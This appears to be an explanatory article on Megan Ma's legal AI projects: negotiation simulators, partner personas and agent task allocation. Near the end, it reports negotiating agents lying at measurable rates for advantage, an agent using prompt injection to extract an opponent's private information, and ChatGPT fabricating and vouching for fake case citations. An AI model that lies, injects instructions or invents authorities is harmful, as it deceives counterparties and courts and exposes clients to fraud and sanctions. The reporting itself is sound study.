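# Megan Ma on generative AI agents and agentic workflows in legal practice

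## What Megan Ma means by agents in legal work

Megan Ma is a legal scholar at Stanford Law School who builds and studies generative AI for lawyers, which is software that produces new text, speech or images on request. She earned her doctorate in law at Sciences Po in Paris, according to Stanford Law School's *Megan Ma*, and wrote it on translating law into computer code. Ma speaks three languages and had noticed that some ideas in one have no exact match in another, so she wanted to know what the law would lose when translated from ordinary language into a programming language. She later became associate director of CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics, where academics, law firms and technology companies develop legal software together. In September 2025 she and the Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko launched the Legal Innovation through Frontier Technology Lab (liftlab),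 with Ma as executive director.

### Goals and tasks

The systems in Ma's work run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that have learned from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. A simple chatbot uses an LLM to answer a person's question, then does nothing until the person asks another. An AI agent is a program, here built on an LLM, that chooses and takes actions to reach a goal.

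Ma defined agents on The Geek in Review (2024), a podcast about legal technology, as programs that take "autonomous decisions based on specified goals", and she stressed that these are "goals and not tasks". Her example of a goal was making sure a client gets the best deal. She added that many agents at the time could not work from a goal that abstract.

For example, suppose a small company is about to buy payroll software, and the seller has sent a twenty-page agreement. The company's lawyer is mainly worried about who pays if the seller leaks staff data.

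With a chatbot, the lawyer pastes in the clause that limits the seller's liability to three months' fees and asks whether the limit is low. The chatbot says it is and suggests twelve months' fees. The lawyer then has to think to ask whether the limit applies to data leaks at all, or whether another clause overrides it, because otherwise these points never come up.

With an agent, the lawyer writes instructions more as they would for a colleague, such as to get this agreement ready for the client to sign this month, with the seller bearing the cost of a leak. The agent reads all twenty pages and finds that a definition on page two excludes regulators' fines, so a higher limit alone would achieve little. It checks an older contract with the same seller for the terms the seller accepted then. It drafts changes to both clauses and returns a redline, a copy of the contract with the proposed changes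 marked. It also flags that only the client can decide whether a higher limit is worth a higher price. The agent checked page two without being told to, but nobody would have stopped it from also giving up a warranty on page nine because that seemed an easy way to close the deal.

Ma uses the term "agentic workflow" for work done in several steps by one or more agents that decide the next step themselves. She told The Geek in Review that one agent may plan the next logical steps, then call on other models to do the research or the writing. Marlene Gebauer, one of the hosts, had understood agents as programs that each do a small job, such as proofreading, within a larger one, such as writing an essay. Ma agreed that agents do that too. The line between goals and tasks is therefore not clean, since the planning agent divides its goal into tasks for the other models. The difference depends on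 who decides the order of the steps. If a programmer fixed it in advance, the system is carrying out tasks, however many models take part.

This mattered to Ma in practice in 2024 because she was building AI opponents for practice negotiations, and a young lawyer learns little from an opponent that follows a script.

A more recent definition takes an engineering perspective. *LLM Agents in Law*, a January survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), begins with the limitations of using an LLM by itself for legal work. The LLM loses track of long matters with many stages. It produces hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, such as an invented court case. Its knowledge ends with its training, so it misses later changes to statutes, and an outsider cannot easily trace how it reached a conclusion.

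The survey then matches these failings with the parts of an agent meant to fix them. Planning breaks a large job, such as investigating a company before buying it, into smaller goals. Memory keeps the facts of a case available from one stage to the next. Tools let the agent look up statutes and judgments in a database, so its answer rests on a source a lawyer can open. For accountability, Liu and colleagues add several checks. The agent rereads its own output for contradictions, other agents cross-examine it, and a human makes the final decision.

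Both definitions include planning, but they otherwise differ. An AI negotiator that bargains skilfully but never consults a statute is an agent by Ma's definition, though it lacks much of what the survey's definition includes. A program that searches case law, drafts a memo and checks the citations, always in that order, has several of the components in the survey's definition but no goal in Ma's sense. Ma's definition describes what a lawyer delegates. The survey's is more useful to a firm choosing a product because it covers sources and checks, which Ma's does not.

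Ma's caution about abstract goals dates from 2024, and the tools have changed since. Stanford Law School's April 2026 feature article *Law, Disrupted* credits the 2025 versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with making legal agents much easier to build. One of its examples is Crosby, a company founded in 2024 that pairs a licensed law firm with an AI business and reviews contracts in under an hour, with lawyers checking the work. Its chief executive, Ryan Daniels, has an aim that is already close to a goal in Ma's sense. He wants to simulate and predict the whole exchange between the two sides of a deal, for now only in simple deals such as software licences.

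### Why finished contracts are not enough

An agent that chooses its own next step needs some information about how lawyers choose theirs. Ma doubts that it can learn this from the documents lawyers produce, and most of her projects start from that doubt. In the May 2024 article *How AI Can Reshape Legal Education + Lawyer Training*, she argued that "the knowledge of the profession is found in the processes, not the product". On *Pioneers and Pathfinders*, a podcast by the law firm Seyfarth, she said that LLMs trained on thousands of contracts can mimic them but do not identify the issues in a contract as a lawyer would.

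Redlines look like a record of a lawyer's thinking, and Ma's team at first assumed that enough of them would make it possible to imitate a partner. But a lawyer marks up a draft after making the decision. Ma told The Geek in Review that the reason for an edit may lie in a client's email, an outside event, or a gut reaction rooted in earlier cases.

Suppose a partner changes a promise to use "best efforts" to "reasonable efforts". The client may have warned that morning that a supplier is failing, the partner may once have lost a case over the phrase, or the change may be habit. The redline is the same in each case, but the reason affects how to handle the next contract. The supplier concern has probably lapsed by then, the lesson from the lost case still holds, and the habitual edit can be traded away for a better price. A model given only the redline can't tell which reason applies.

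What is missing is usually called tacit knowledge, meaning what experienced lawyers know how to do but have not written down and may find hard to state. In *Dr. Megan Ma On The Future of AI in Legal*, a podcast from the legal AI company Eudia, Ma described two earlier attempts to capture it in legal software. Expert systems, which follow rules that people write by hand, were precise but worked only in very narrow areas. Contract playbooks, which set out a standard position on each clause, required senior lawyers to explain from the top down what they do almost automatically. Ma would rather collect lawyers' war stories, notes and edits and let a model find the pattern. Her slides for a later talk, in February 2026, Ma (2026), in *AI & Dispute Resolution*, list "Training on Tacit Knowledge" as one of two things still missing, along with "Quantifying Expertise".

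There is some evidence that experts read the same contract differently. Nyarko and Ma asked 12 experienced attorneys to find the problems in a dozen contracts. According to Stanford Law School, all 12 thought the contracts were bad, but no two agreed on why. The exercise was small, but the disagreement suggests that the attorneys' reasons did not come from the text alone. But it also means there may be no common legal process for a model to learn, only the habits of particular lawyers. Nyarko considers it an open research question how far an AI system should pool the knowledge of many practitioners and how far it should follow one.

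The premise also has a weakness, which has grown as models have improved. Ma's list of the finished products that models learn from includes briefs and case law as well as contracts. Briefs make arguments, and judicial opinions explain why courts decided as they did. Textbooks and practice guides tell a buyer's lawyer which clauses to resist and why. A contract may not include the reasons for its terms, but much other legal writing explains such reasons, and a strong model can apply them to the contract. Shown the change from "best efforts" to "reasonable efforts", it could list the likely motives much as a lawyer from another firm would. Liftlab itself gets a good deal of information from finished documents. One of its tools uses thousands of court opinions to find contract wording that has tended to end in disputes.

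Ma told Eudia that the current technology "picks up on that implicit knowledge very quickly" and does not need "a ton of examples". On the earlier podcast, she had said that imitating a partner takes less data than people expect, provided it is the right data. Both remarks still assume that someone must supply examples of the lawyer's own work. But they are hard to reconcile with her statement to Seyfarth that the technology "lacks the ability to think like a lawyer", because a system that needs only a few examples to pick up a partner's way of reasoning must already have most of that ability.

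A study led by Nyarko offers quantitative support for this doubt. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) reports that 16 law professors wrote answers to 40 questions on contract law, then graded a mixed set of answers without knowing which came from colleagues and which from an LLM. The AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Explaining contract law to a student is a kind of legal reasoning, and the professors judged that models trained mainly on text did it better than their colleagues. But the written record is richest on questions like these, and the study did not involve a client, a history between the parties, or a partner who dislikes a particular phrase.

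So the premise looks too strong as a claim about legal reasoning in general, because models do seem to learn much of that reasoning from text. It holds up better for facts and preferences that nobody has written down. However good an agent is at inference, it can't work out from a redline what was said on a telephone call, so a lawyer who wants it to act on that call will have to tell it what was said.

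### From five projects to liftlab

In the May 2024 article Ma announced five projects at CodeX, each of them an attempt to capture some part of legal work that documents leave out:

1. A negotiation simulator lets young lawyers practise the sale of a company against AI counsel at several levels of difficulty.
2. A deposition reviewer gives a lawyer feedback on the questioning of a witness before trial, measured against the aims the lawyer set beforehand.
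3. "Implicit redlining", an add-in for Microsoft Word, looks for the unstated rules behind a partner's edits and comments and builds a persona of that partner from them.
4. A simulated law firm has LLM agents work with one another to test how efficient a firm's procedures are, alongside a plan for an autonomous AI colleague for small legal teams.
5. Supervisory AI agents monitor the use of other AI systems and help to verify that it meets the professional rules for lawyers.

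The team had released an early version of the simulator, and experienced litigators were trying out a prototype of the deposition reviewer. The other three were still in development or in case studies.

Liftlab officially launched in September 2025, but it existed in some form by May, when Seyfarth's *Best of Pioneers and Pathfinders* (2025) introduced Ma as its executive director. beSpacific's *Law firm partners*, an excerpt from a Reuters column, describes the launch as a way to formalize what Ma and Nyarko were already doing. Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law Unveils liftlab, a Groundbreaking AI Initiative* (2025) gives the lab's purpose as making legal services better and more widely accessible, whereas most legal AI had aimed at doing routine work faster. The lab builds prototypes with law firms and tests them. Ma argues that it belongs in a university because many firms want to try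 AI tools but lack the time or means to evaluate them, and the lab offers them a neutral place to do so. Its founding advisers include the law firms Cleary Gottlieb, Davis Wright Tremaine and Vorys, as well as Harvey, which sells legal AI and so has a stake in the results of such evaluations.

Three of the five projects clearly continue. In June 2026, the highlighted projects on the web page of Stanford Law School's *Legal Innovation through Frontier Technology Lab (liftlab)* included legal personas, simulations of law firms' internal processes, and simulation training in negotiation and other skills. The personas project is the redlining project under a broader name.

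The deposition work had no entry of its own in June, but in August *Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which Ma and Nyarko co-wrote, presented a deposition simulator called WitnessSim. It plays the witness, whereas the 2024 tool assessed the lawyer's performance. In a blind comparison, attorneys showed no systematic preference between real and simulated testimony, and the simulated witness changed its behaviour according to how the lawyer phrased a question. That is good evidence that the witness is believable, but a comparison of testimony cannot show whether lawyers who practise on it go on to question real witnesses better.

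The June list included neither Supervisory AI nor the autonomous colleague. It covered only highlighted projects, so their absence does not prove that the work has stopped. By October, Stanford Law School had reduced the page to four broad headings (evaluation, better legal services, education, and methods of legal analysis) and moved descriptions of individual projects to a separate site.

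## How the negotiation simulator and the partner personas work

Junior lawyers at large firms have traditionally learned by doing a lot of routine work. After a few hundred contracts, they began to see which clauses caused trouble. Ma told Eudia that AI tools are taking this work away because they can now write first drafts, and asked what firms will use to train junior lawyers instead. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) reported that by May 2026 AI was already eliminating some of the entry-level work that trains lawyers at elite firms.

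Ma said some clients make the problem worse by asking firms to keep associates, the salaried lawyers below partner, off their cases because they don't want anyone training on their matters. When a firm gets paid only if it wins, some partners let associates watch but not take part. In Canada, where Ma is from, new lawyers spend a year as low-paid trainees. The United States has no such year, so new lawyers there get few chances to make mistakes safely.

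The old system did not train lawyers very well, though. Steve Poor, who hosts the Seyfarth podcast, told Ma that the routine work had only ever been a proxy for training, and Ma agreed. She added that firms reward partners for improving their own craft more than for mentoring, and that some partners who bring in a lot of business want to teach but can't do it clearly. Emily Kapur, a partner at Quinn Emanuel, told Stanford Law School that AI gives junior associates a chance to learn faster. A replacement therefore has to give young lawyers decisions to make and feedback on what they missed, but it need not reproduce the thousand contracts. Ma's negotiation simulator mainly provides the decisions, and her personas of senior partners mainly provide the feedback.

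### Inside the negotiation simulator

CodeX built the simulator with Flatiron Law Group, a firm that specialises in mergers and acquisitions, and two researchers from KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. Flatiron's Leonard Nuara and Conrad Everhard spent hours telling the team about deals they had worked on. Ma, Hammoud and colleagues released an early version as open-source software in August 2024 (*M&A Negotiation Simulator*).

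DealMentor appears to be the product name of the same project. Law360's *Lawyer AI Personas Are Coming To Law Firms* describes DealMentor as a platform that Flatiron and CodeX created to teach deal negotiation. Ma's open code, *negotiation-agent*, is posted under an account called DealMentor on the software-sharing site Hugging Face. Ma told Seyfarth that the open version is "very primitive" and that law firms can help build fuller versions for their own use, so the version a class uses today may be quite different from the 2024 code.

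Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford’s Codex + Flatiron Launch GenAI M&A Training Simulator* (2024) describes the sample deal as the sale of a fictional company that provides online software to small and medium-sized retailers. The trainee represents the buyer and an AI agent represents the seller.

In the fuller version that Ma described to The Geek in Review, the trainee starts in a client room to find out what the client needs. Ma's example is a small-company owner who would rather talk about building the business from nothing, so the trainee has to draw out the facts that matter to the deal. The trainee then moves to the negotiation room and bargains with the AI counsel by text or voice. If a tax question comes up, such as how to structure the merged company, the trainee can leave the room and consult a separate tax agent. The AI counsel can also consult the tax agent, and decides for itself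 when to. Ma wants trainees to learn when to ask for help as well as how to bargain.

For each reply, the AI counsel works out what the user believes, then what its own side intends and wants, and then what to do. Ma did not name this design, but it closely resembles the belief-desire-intention model, which AI researchers adapted from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning. In the standard model, beliefs are what an agent takes to be true, desires are the outcomes it would like, and intentions are the plans it has committed to for now, which keep it from changing course after every message. Ma's version seems to combine desire with intention, and its beliefs are mainly about the other negotiator.

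Suppose the trainee asks twice for a promise that the company has never lost customer data. The agent may infer that the trainee suspects a breach. Its goal is to close the sale while leaving the seller with little liability, so it decides to reassure the buyer with a limited promise that covers only the last two years. If the trainee rejects this and asks for a lower price, the agent revises its view of what the buyer cares about and tries something else, whereas a scripted opponent would need a prepared answer to every demand.

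### The data breach

The simulator has three levels of difficulty, and a data breach at the company for sale shows how they differ. At the junior level, the trainee negotiates ordinary representations and warranties, which are statements about the company that the seller promises are true, for example that it owns its software and has had no security incidents. If a statement is false, the buyer can usually claim money.

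At the senior level, the trainee learns that someone has broken into the company's databases and leaked customer data, so the seller can no longer truthfully promise that there have been no incidents. Listing the breach as an exception would be easy and would make the promise true again, but it would leave the buyer with no claim over it. Ma describes the task only as reworking the promises and the liability. A common solution is an indemnity, in which the seller agrees to cover any losses from this breach, and the buyer holds back part of the price for a year or two in case they arise.

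At the partner level, the breach turns out to show that the company's whole security system is unsound. An indemnity for one incident is not much use if there may be others that nobody has found. Ma suggests that the buyer's lawyer might propose an asset sale instead of an equity sale. In an equity sale, the buyer takes over the company itself, including unknown legal claims. In an asset sale, the buyer chooses what to take, such as the software and the customer contracts, and can usually leave most of the old liabilities behind.

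That creates new problems for the trainee. The insecure software is one of the assets, so the buyer still has to repair it. Some customers may have to agree to the transfer of their contracts. The seller may also owe more tax on an asset sale and want a higher price to make up for it, so this would be a good time for the trainee to consult the tax agent.

The open version is simpler. According to Artificial Lawyer, the trainee first picks a level and then reads a description of the new facts, so the breach is less of a surprise than Ma's account suggests. The trainee also decides when the deal is good enough to stop, and can then save the conversation and send it to a mentoring partner. But a trainee who never thought of an indemnity may stop early, satisfied with the deal. Someone has to read the transcript to catch this, and partners already had little time.

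The choice of LLM may also affect what a trainee learns. Ma told Eudia that users had noticed that agents running on a model from Mistral, a French AI company, "almost always walk away from the deal", and wondered whether French training data was the reason. This evidence is anecdotal, and Ma did not say how many sessions there were, which Mistral model they used, or whether other models had the same instructions.

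*An Essay on Whether We Can Train Bots* (2026) finds the opposite fault in untrained bots, which are relentlessly reasonable and too ready to volunteer sensitive information. The essay still describes a well-designed bot as useful, comparing it to a tennis ball machine because a teacher can use it to set the same difficult shot again and again. It compares two students in a role-play to novices sent out on court to see what happens.

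### From redlines to interviews

A legal persona is an LLM-based imitation of how a particular lawyer reasons, advises and edits. In 2024 Ma's team built personas mainly from redlines. A Canadian law firm supplied contracts in up to ten versions, and the team extracted the differences between versions and trained a model on them. Ma asked the firm for a particularly difficult partner, since a strong personality would be easier to recognize in tests. Because edits do not include the reasons for them, the team added the partner's handwritten notes and lists of issues to look for.

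CodeX later changed its method, and Law360 reports that it now interviews a senior lawyer for two to five hours and feeds the transcript into an LLM. The interview covers turning points in the lawyer's career and skills that have become almost automatic. Ma's example of such a skill is a litigator's ability to look at a brief for nine seconds and know how the arguments will turn out. If a partner has only two hours, the team spends one on the turning points and one on the skills.

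An interview can bring out reasons that were never written down, and it is much quicker than collecting ten drafts of every contract. But it depends on what the partner can put into words, which is the weakness Ma saw in contract playbooks. Asking for stories probably helps, because people often remember a case better than they can state a rule. Still, the litigator may not know what they noticed in those nine seconds. Redlines show what a partner did, so they may now be most useful for checking the persona built from the interview.

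In the version Ma described in 2024, a junior lawyer marks up a draft in Microsoft Word and then selects a partner. The edits from that partner's persona appear over the junior's own.

Suppose the draft says that, to the seller's knowledge, the company has had no security incidents in the past year. The junior changes one year to two. One partner's persona also strikes out "to the seller's knowledge", since otherwise the buyer would have to prove what the seller knew. A second partner's persona keeps those words and adds an indemnity. The junior, who had not noticed the phrase, can now ask the real partner about it. Ma wants juniors to arrive at such meetings with their questions ranked by importance. However, a junior in a hurry could accept all the edits and learn very little.

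Ma also wants personas to explain things better than the partners do. She told Seyfarth that a persona could keep a partner's personality but draw a map of the whole deal for a junior who learns visually.

### Vorys and Atelier

The best-documented user is Vorys, Sater, Seymour and Pease, a 375-attorney firm based in Ohio that has worked with liftlab on personas of 19 of its partners. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026) reports that the developers used interviews about each lawyer's judgment, values and approach to practice, and did not train the system on the lawyers' work product.

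In *The Law Firm Turning Its Partners Into Chatbots*, Mehta gives examples from the testing phase. A litigator used several personas to strengthen the legal theory in a brief to the US Supreme Court. An intellectual property lawyer used the tool to work through a difficult section of a patent, and associates got simulated comments on their drafts before handing them in. The firm requires human review of the output and says that personas do not replace lawyers, but this does not settle who is responsible for a persona's bad advice.

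Vorys' *Artificial Intelligence* page lists a *60 Minutes* appearance in October 2026, in which the partner Kim Herlihy discussed the personas. It also lists a Stanford Law School video about them in November.

Atelier applies the same idea to cross-examination. Liftlab's team developed it with Three Crowns, an international arbitration firm whose chief executive, Hugh Carlson, couldn't find good tools for training associates. Law360 reported that the platform would use personas of the firm's partners to give associates feedback. Stanford Law School's April 2026 article says that the *Financial Times* recognised Atelier at its legal innovation awards in December 2025. It also says that the tools developed with Three Crowns use open-source code and public data, so law schools can use them too.

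### What anyone has measured

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how closely a persona matches its lawyer. The evidence so far is mostly impressions from people at the firms. Scott Powell, a Vorys partner who had doubts at first, told Reuters that the answers were "shockingly sounding a lot like me". Nate Jedinak, who directs software and data at the firm, compared a persona to a low-resolution map of a person's brain. These impressions are limited evidence because imitating how a lawyer sounds is easier than making the decisions he would make, and because Vorys is one of liftlab's founding advisers.

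A better test would give the persona an old draft that the partner once marked up, without the edits, and count how many of those edits the persona makes. An ordinary LLM should get the same draft, to show how much the interview added. The partner should also mark it up again, since people do not always agree with themselves a year later, and the persona should not have to match the original edits more closely than the partner does.

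Hurd and Jun, two Liftlab researchers, outlined a project that predicts lawyers' preferences from datasets of negotiations and of choices between pairs of options. They extract features that distinguish one lawyer from another, use them to guide a model's output, and test whether the model predicts choices and strategic behaviour better than one with no information about the individual. Their outline includes no results.

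A persona's high score can be misleading unless it is compared with a general model's. Suppose a partner chooses between 100 pairs of clauses and agrees with most other lawyers on 80 of them. A general model that predicts only what most lawyers prefer will score 80%. A persona that scores 82% captures very little that is specific to the partner.

Whether individual personas do better than a pooled expert is also an open question, according to Nyarko. Vorys quotes Powell as saying that a composite "best M&A lawyer" handles basic questions well, but that the nuance and skill of specific attorneys give better results. The firm has not published a comparison. Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law Technology thinks firms would gain more by building AI around the skills a task requires, and told Reuters that a persona "glorifies the individual personality of a lawyer".

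Nuara, who helped build DealMentor, partly agrees. He told Law360 that a persona is useful when someone wants a particular person's perspective, but that many tasks do not need one. That seems right, because a junior whose draft is going to Powell tomorrow should ask the Powell persona, but Powell's habits matter much less when the question is whether a clause is enforceable. The litigator who consulted several personas about one brief was already pooling their views manually.

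There is even less evidence that trainees improve. Dechert tried a liftlab deal simulator with its summer associates in 2025, but neither Mehta nor beSpacific's extract from Reuters includes any results. Béland, of the engineering faculty at Queen's University in Canada, describes using DealMentor in a dispute resolution course, where 40 students tried it as an opponent, a coach and an adviser. Béland found the exercise engaging and would structure it more explicitly next time, with students comparing the AI's advice with their own reasoning. Béland does not say whether the students negotiated better afterwards.

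The study of WitnessSim, the deposition simulator, did not measure learning either. To measure learning from the negotiation simulator, researchers would have to randomly assign trainees to it or to ordinary role-play, then have all of them negotiate with people.

### Could the agents negotiate for clients?

Outside liftlab, *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents bargain against people. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, negotiated with students on a business school's negotiation course. Each side's score was its share of the "pie", the total gain from making a deal instead of walking away. If a side values the deal at *u* and its best alternative at *b*, its gain is *u* − *b*, and its share is that gain divided by the sum of both sides' gains.

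In one exercise, the student was selling a property to the agent and they negotiated only the price. Across 68 sessions, the agent took 60.3% of the pie on average. If the seller could get $500,000 elsewhere and the buyer would pay up to $600,000, the pie would be the $100,000 difference. A student with the average share of 39.7% would sell for $539,700, compared with $550,000 under an even split.

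The second exercise was a job offer with several terms, so the two sides could trade concessions and both gain. The students, who had just had extra coaching on this kind of bargaining, took 53.8% of the pie across 40 sessions, but the difference from an even split was not statistically significant. GPT-5 did clearly better than the students on price and about as well on the more complicated deal. The students all came from one school, though Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students did about as well as professional negotiators.

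This is encouraging for the simulator, since a strong current model should make a demanding opponent. It also suggests that the bots' excessive niceness depends on the model and its instructions. Across 13 models, none from Mistral, the share of negotiations between agents that ended in a deal ranged from 78.9% to 96.5%, so no model came close to walking away every time.

PieArena is much weaker support for sending an agent to negotiate for a client, because its agents received private instructions that put a number on every possible outcome. Clients don't provide such numbers, which is why Ma's simulator has a client room. For example, a founder may say that only price matters and then refuse to sign because the buyer plans to close the original office.

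The agents also lied to each other in negotiation games. Zhu and colleagues used an LLM judge, which they checked against human annotators, to estimate lie rates of about 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the value being negotiated. A trainee might learn from a dishonest opponent, but professional rules generally forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to the other side, and a client whose agent lies could face a fraud claim. The models also differed in arithmetic. GPT-5.2 made no errors, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 became less accurate when the researchers gave it extra planning steps.

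Ma told Law360 that the main use for personas is training, and in her interviews about the simulator she does not propose letting agents negotiate for clients. The closest project to that is Specter, a prototype for which she wrote a foreword. *Adversarial Anticipation* (Garg, 2024) describes how two lawyer agents negotiate a deal with each other hundreds of times in parallel. The most successful strategies then go into an AI opponent, and a human lawyer practises against it before negotiating for the client against the real one.

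An agent that spoke for the client would also face opponents who attack the software. MIT Sloan describes a competition between negotiating agents in which one of the agents most successful at claiming value used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages to make the other agent reveal private information. A human lawyer would probably recognise the request as improper and refuse. A trainee practising with the simulator has no reason to try prompt injection, so good results there are very weak evidence of how an agent would perform against such opponents.

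## Which legal tasks to give to agents and how to judge the results

Ma divides legal work by whether a task needs the same answer every time. She told Eudia that many people who adopt generative AI mistakenly want to get rid of all their older software. Expert systems always give the same response to the same input, so they suit work that needs exact answers, while LLMs are better at strategy and role play. A legal team should therefore break a problem into parts and give each part to the person or tool that does it best, which Ma calls the division of machine labor. She says less about which parts people should keep, and describes the choice as more of an art than a science.

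Expert systems are only as accurate as their rules, although Ma associates them with complete accuracy. If a programmer enters a notice period of 30 days and the contract says 60, the software will get the deadline wrong every time. But the error is always the same, so someone can find it and fix it once. In *Toward an Ethical Human-Computer Division of Labor in Law Practice*, Aidid (2024) also separates deterministic from probabilistic technologies and considers how much error a task can tolerate.

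### One contract in fifteen steps

In *When should lawyers step in?*, the legal software company Josef's summary of an interview with her, Ma says that every contract involves "15 sub-steps" and that "no one talks about those sub-steps", but she does not list them. The table below, which is not Ma's own, illustrates how her principle might apply to the payroll software agreement from earlier.

| Step | Who does it |
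|---|---|
| 1. Ask the client what it wants and what worries it | Lawyer |
| 2. Check that the draft is the latest version and has all its schedules | Rule-based software |
| 3. Find undefined terms and broken cross-references | Rule-based software |
| 4. Calculate renewal and notice dates | Rule-based software |
| 5. Summarize what each side promises | LLM |
| 6. Compare the clauses with the client's usual positions | LLM |
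| 7. Research the data protection law that applies | LLM with a legal database |
| 8. Find what the seller accepted in older contracts | LLM |
| 9. Work out how the clauses affect one another | LLM |
| 10. Decide which risks matter to this client | Lawyer |
| 11. Draft the changes | LLM |
| 12. Play the seller and predict its objections | LLM |
| 13. Decide what to give up in return for what | Lawyer and client |
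| 14. Compare the signing copy with the approved draft, word for word | Rule-based software |
| 15. Approve the contract | Lawyer |

Some of these steps involve two kinds of work. In step 4, software can calculate the date exactly, but an LLM probably has to find the notice period in the text first. If the LLM picks the wrong clause, the software will produce a precise but wrong deadline.

Small error rates also compound. If an LLM did all 15 steps and got each one right 98% of the time, with independent errors, it would complete the review without a mistake only 74% of the time (0.98 to the power of 15). This is a reason to use exact software where it exists and to check the work between steps.

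An agent could carry out steps 2 to 9 in any order it chooses, using the rule-based software as a tool, and then return to the lawyer. Current agents can also write a short program to calculate a date, so part of the division of labor now happens inside the agent. Steps 10 and 13 are harder to hand over because they depend on what the client will accept, which the client may not know until someone asks.

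### Research, drafting and negotiation

Ma's rule leaves out how easily anyone can evaluate an AI system's results. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) argues that this differs greatly between legal tasks, depending on whether there is an identifiable correct answer and whether the relevant information is observable.

In legal research, a database can easily confirm whether a court decision exists. Judging whether the decision helps the client is harder because it is a matter of argument, so an LLM can suggest a reading, but a lawyer should open the decision and check it.

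Legal Tech Monitor (2025) reports that both legal and general-purpose AI systems were at least as accurate as lawyers in a research benchmark by the testing company Vals AI. The main exception was the 50-state survey, which asks how every US state treats the same issue. Vals AI (2025) suggests that AI products would do much better on these surveys with a specialist workflow than with a basic prompt. This fits Ma's approach, since a fixed program can make sure the system covers all 50 states while an LLM reads each state's law.

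LawNext (2025) describes a test of 13 AI tools on 30 contract drafting tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best tool, produced reliable drafts 73.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the best human lawyer. If both did all 30 tasks, that is 22 reliable drafts against 21, so the result is better read as a tie. Gemini's drafts were also unreliable in about one task out of four, although newer models have probably improved on this.

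Ma would have LLMs role-play the other side while a lawyer prepares for a negotiation, but the lawyer would still speak for the client.

### The simulated firm and the autonomous colleague

The simulated law firm applies role play to a whole organisation. In her 2024 article, Ma planned to build LLM agents that represent different members of a firm and interact in a simulated social network. The team would then see how different actions and interactions affect the value the firm produces. She took the idea from research on generative agents, LLM-based characters that remember events and respond to one another, and from the use of that research in medicine.

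For example, a firm might want to know whether associates should show a partner each clause as they finish it or wait until the whole draft is ready. The simulation could run the same contract both ways, count the corrections, and measure the time the partner spends. A real firm would struggle to run this experiment because it rarely does the same deal twice.

But agents may not behave like the people they represent. An associate may hide a problem from a partner who gets angry, or put off dull work until Friday, and an agent will do neither unless someone designs it to. Until researchers compare a simulation with records from a real firm, its results are only suggestions for what the firm might try.

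The second plan was for "autonomous legal colleagues". Ma wanted to develop "the first legal Devin", a reference to Devin, an AI agent that writes software, to help in-house lawyers, small specialist firms and legal aid teams distribute their work. These teams have the most to gain because they have the fewest people, but they also have the least time to check an agent's work, so one that needs close supervision may save them little time.

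Ma described both as aims in 2024. In June 2026, Stanford Law School still said only that liftlab was exploring simulations of firms' internal processes. Neither project appears to have produced a published result.

### The dispute over hallucination

Ma told Eudia that hallucination is "a red herring". She argued that LLMs were never supposed to be completely accurate, so a lawyer who demands complete accuracy is looking at the wrong technology. Lawyers who understand how LLMs work will choose their uses more wisely, and hallucination then becomes a secondary drawback to account for.

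This is convincing for a practice negotiation, where the trainee loses very little if the AI seller invents a former customer. The same kind of mistake in a court filing can harm the client and end a lawyer's career.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and its answer was yes. When the court demanded copies, the lawyers filed fake opinions that ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

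Ma could fairly answer that the lawyers misused the chatbot by asking it a question they should have put to a database.

*Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeals court decision, is harder to answer this way. The lawyer said he wrote the drafts himself and then used ChatGPT to improve the writing. The court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, and fined him $10,000. Improving a lawyer's own prose sounds like a sensible use of an LLM, so choosing the task carefully would not have been enough. Agents make this problem worse because they choose some of the tasks themselves.

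English courts have also been strict about lawyers' use of AI. Bajina, in *Is the legal profession ready for agentic AI?*, describes the 2025 ruling in *Ayinde*, which held that a tool such as ChatGPT could not do reliable legal research and warned that lawyers who file unchecked AI output risk sanctions as serious as contempt proceedings. The remark about research soon became outdated, given the Vals AI results from later that year, but the warning still applies because a tool's high average accuracy is no defence for a lawyer whose brief cites a case that does not exist.

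Josef quotes Ma as saying that hallucination is "fundamental to how the technology works". According to the company's summary, she wants vendors to design systems that help users notice when something seems wrong and step in, including through alarms that call in a lawyer. She also described a Microsoft Word add-in that got a lukewarm reception until her team moved it to a clean page in a web browser. Users then said it was what they needed, although the team had not changed the underlying system.

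The story shows that an interface can make lawyers like a tool more, but not that it helps them catch errors. A cleaner page might even make errors harder to catch by making the same output look more trustworthy. A better design for legal research would show each cited decision next to the sentence that relies on it, and block the export of a brief if a database has no record of a case it cites. That database check needs no LLM, so Ma's division of labor offers a good remedy for invented citations. But it works only if firms take hallucination seriously enough to build the check, so calling hallucination a "red herring" goes too far.

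### How lawyers judge the work

Firms can choose tasks wisely only if someone measures how well machines do them. In *Motivations for Reframing Large Language Model Benchmarking for Legal Applications*, Ranjan and Ma (2024) criticised existing tests for asking models to recall obscure statutes and court opinions, which is a poor measure of how well they do everyday legal work. They also objected to BigLaw Bench, a set of tests by the legal AI company Harvey, because the way it awarded points seemed arbitrary. They proposed asking senior lawyers which piece of work they preferred, and why, without telling them who had produced it.

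Their poster, *Motivations for Reframing Legal Large Language Model Benchmarking*, gives the example of an employment discrimination claim, where the work includes a research memo, a motion to dismiss, a draft of the other side's likely response and a settlement agreement. Ma told Eudia that her team had since run such an exercise, in which partners ranked work by associates, general LLMs and commercial legal tools. She expected the results to be "quite surprising".

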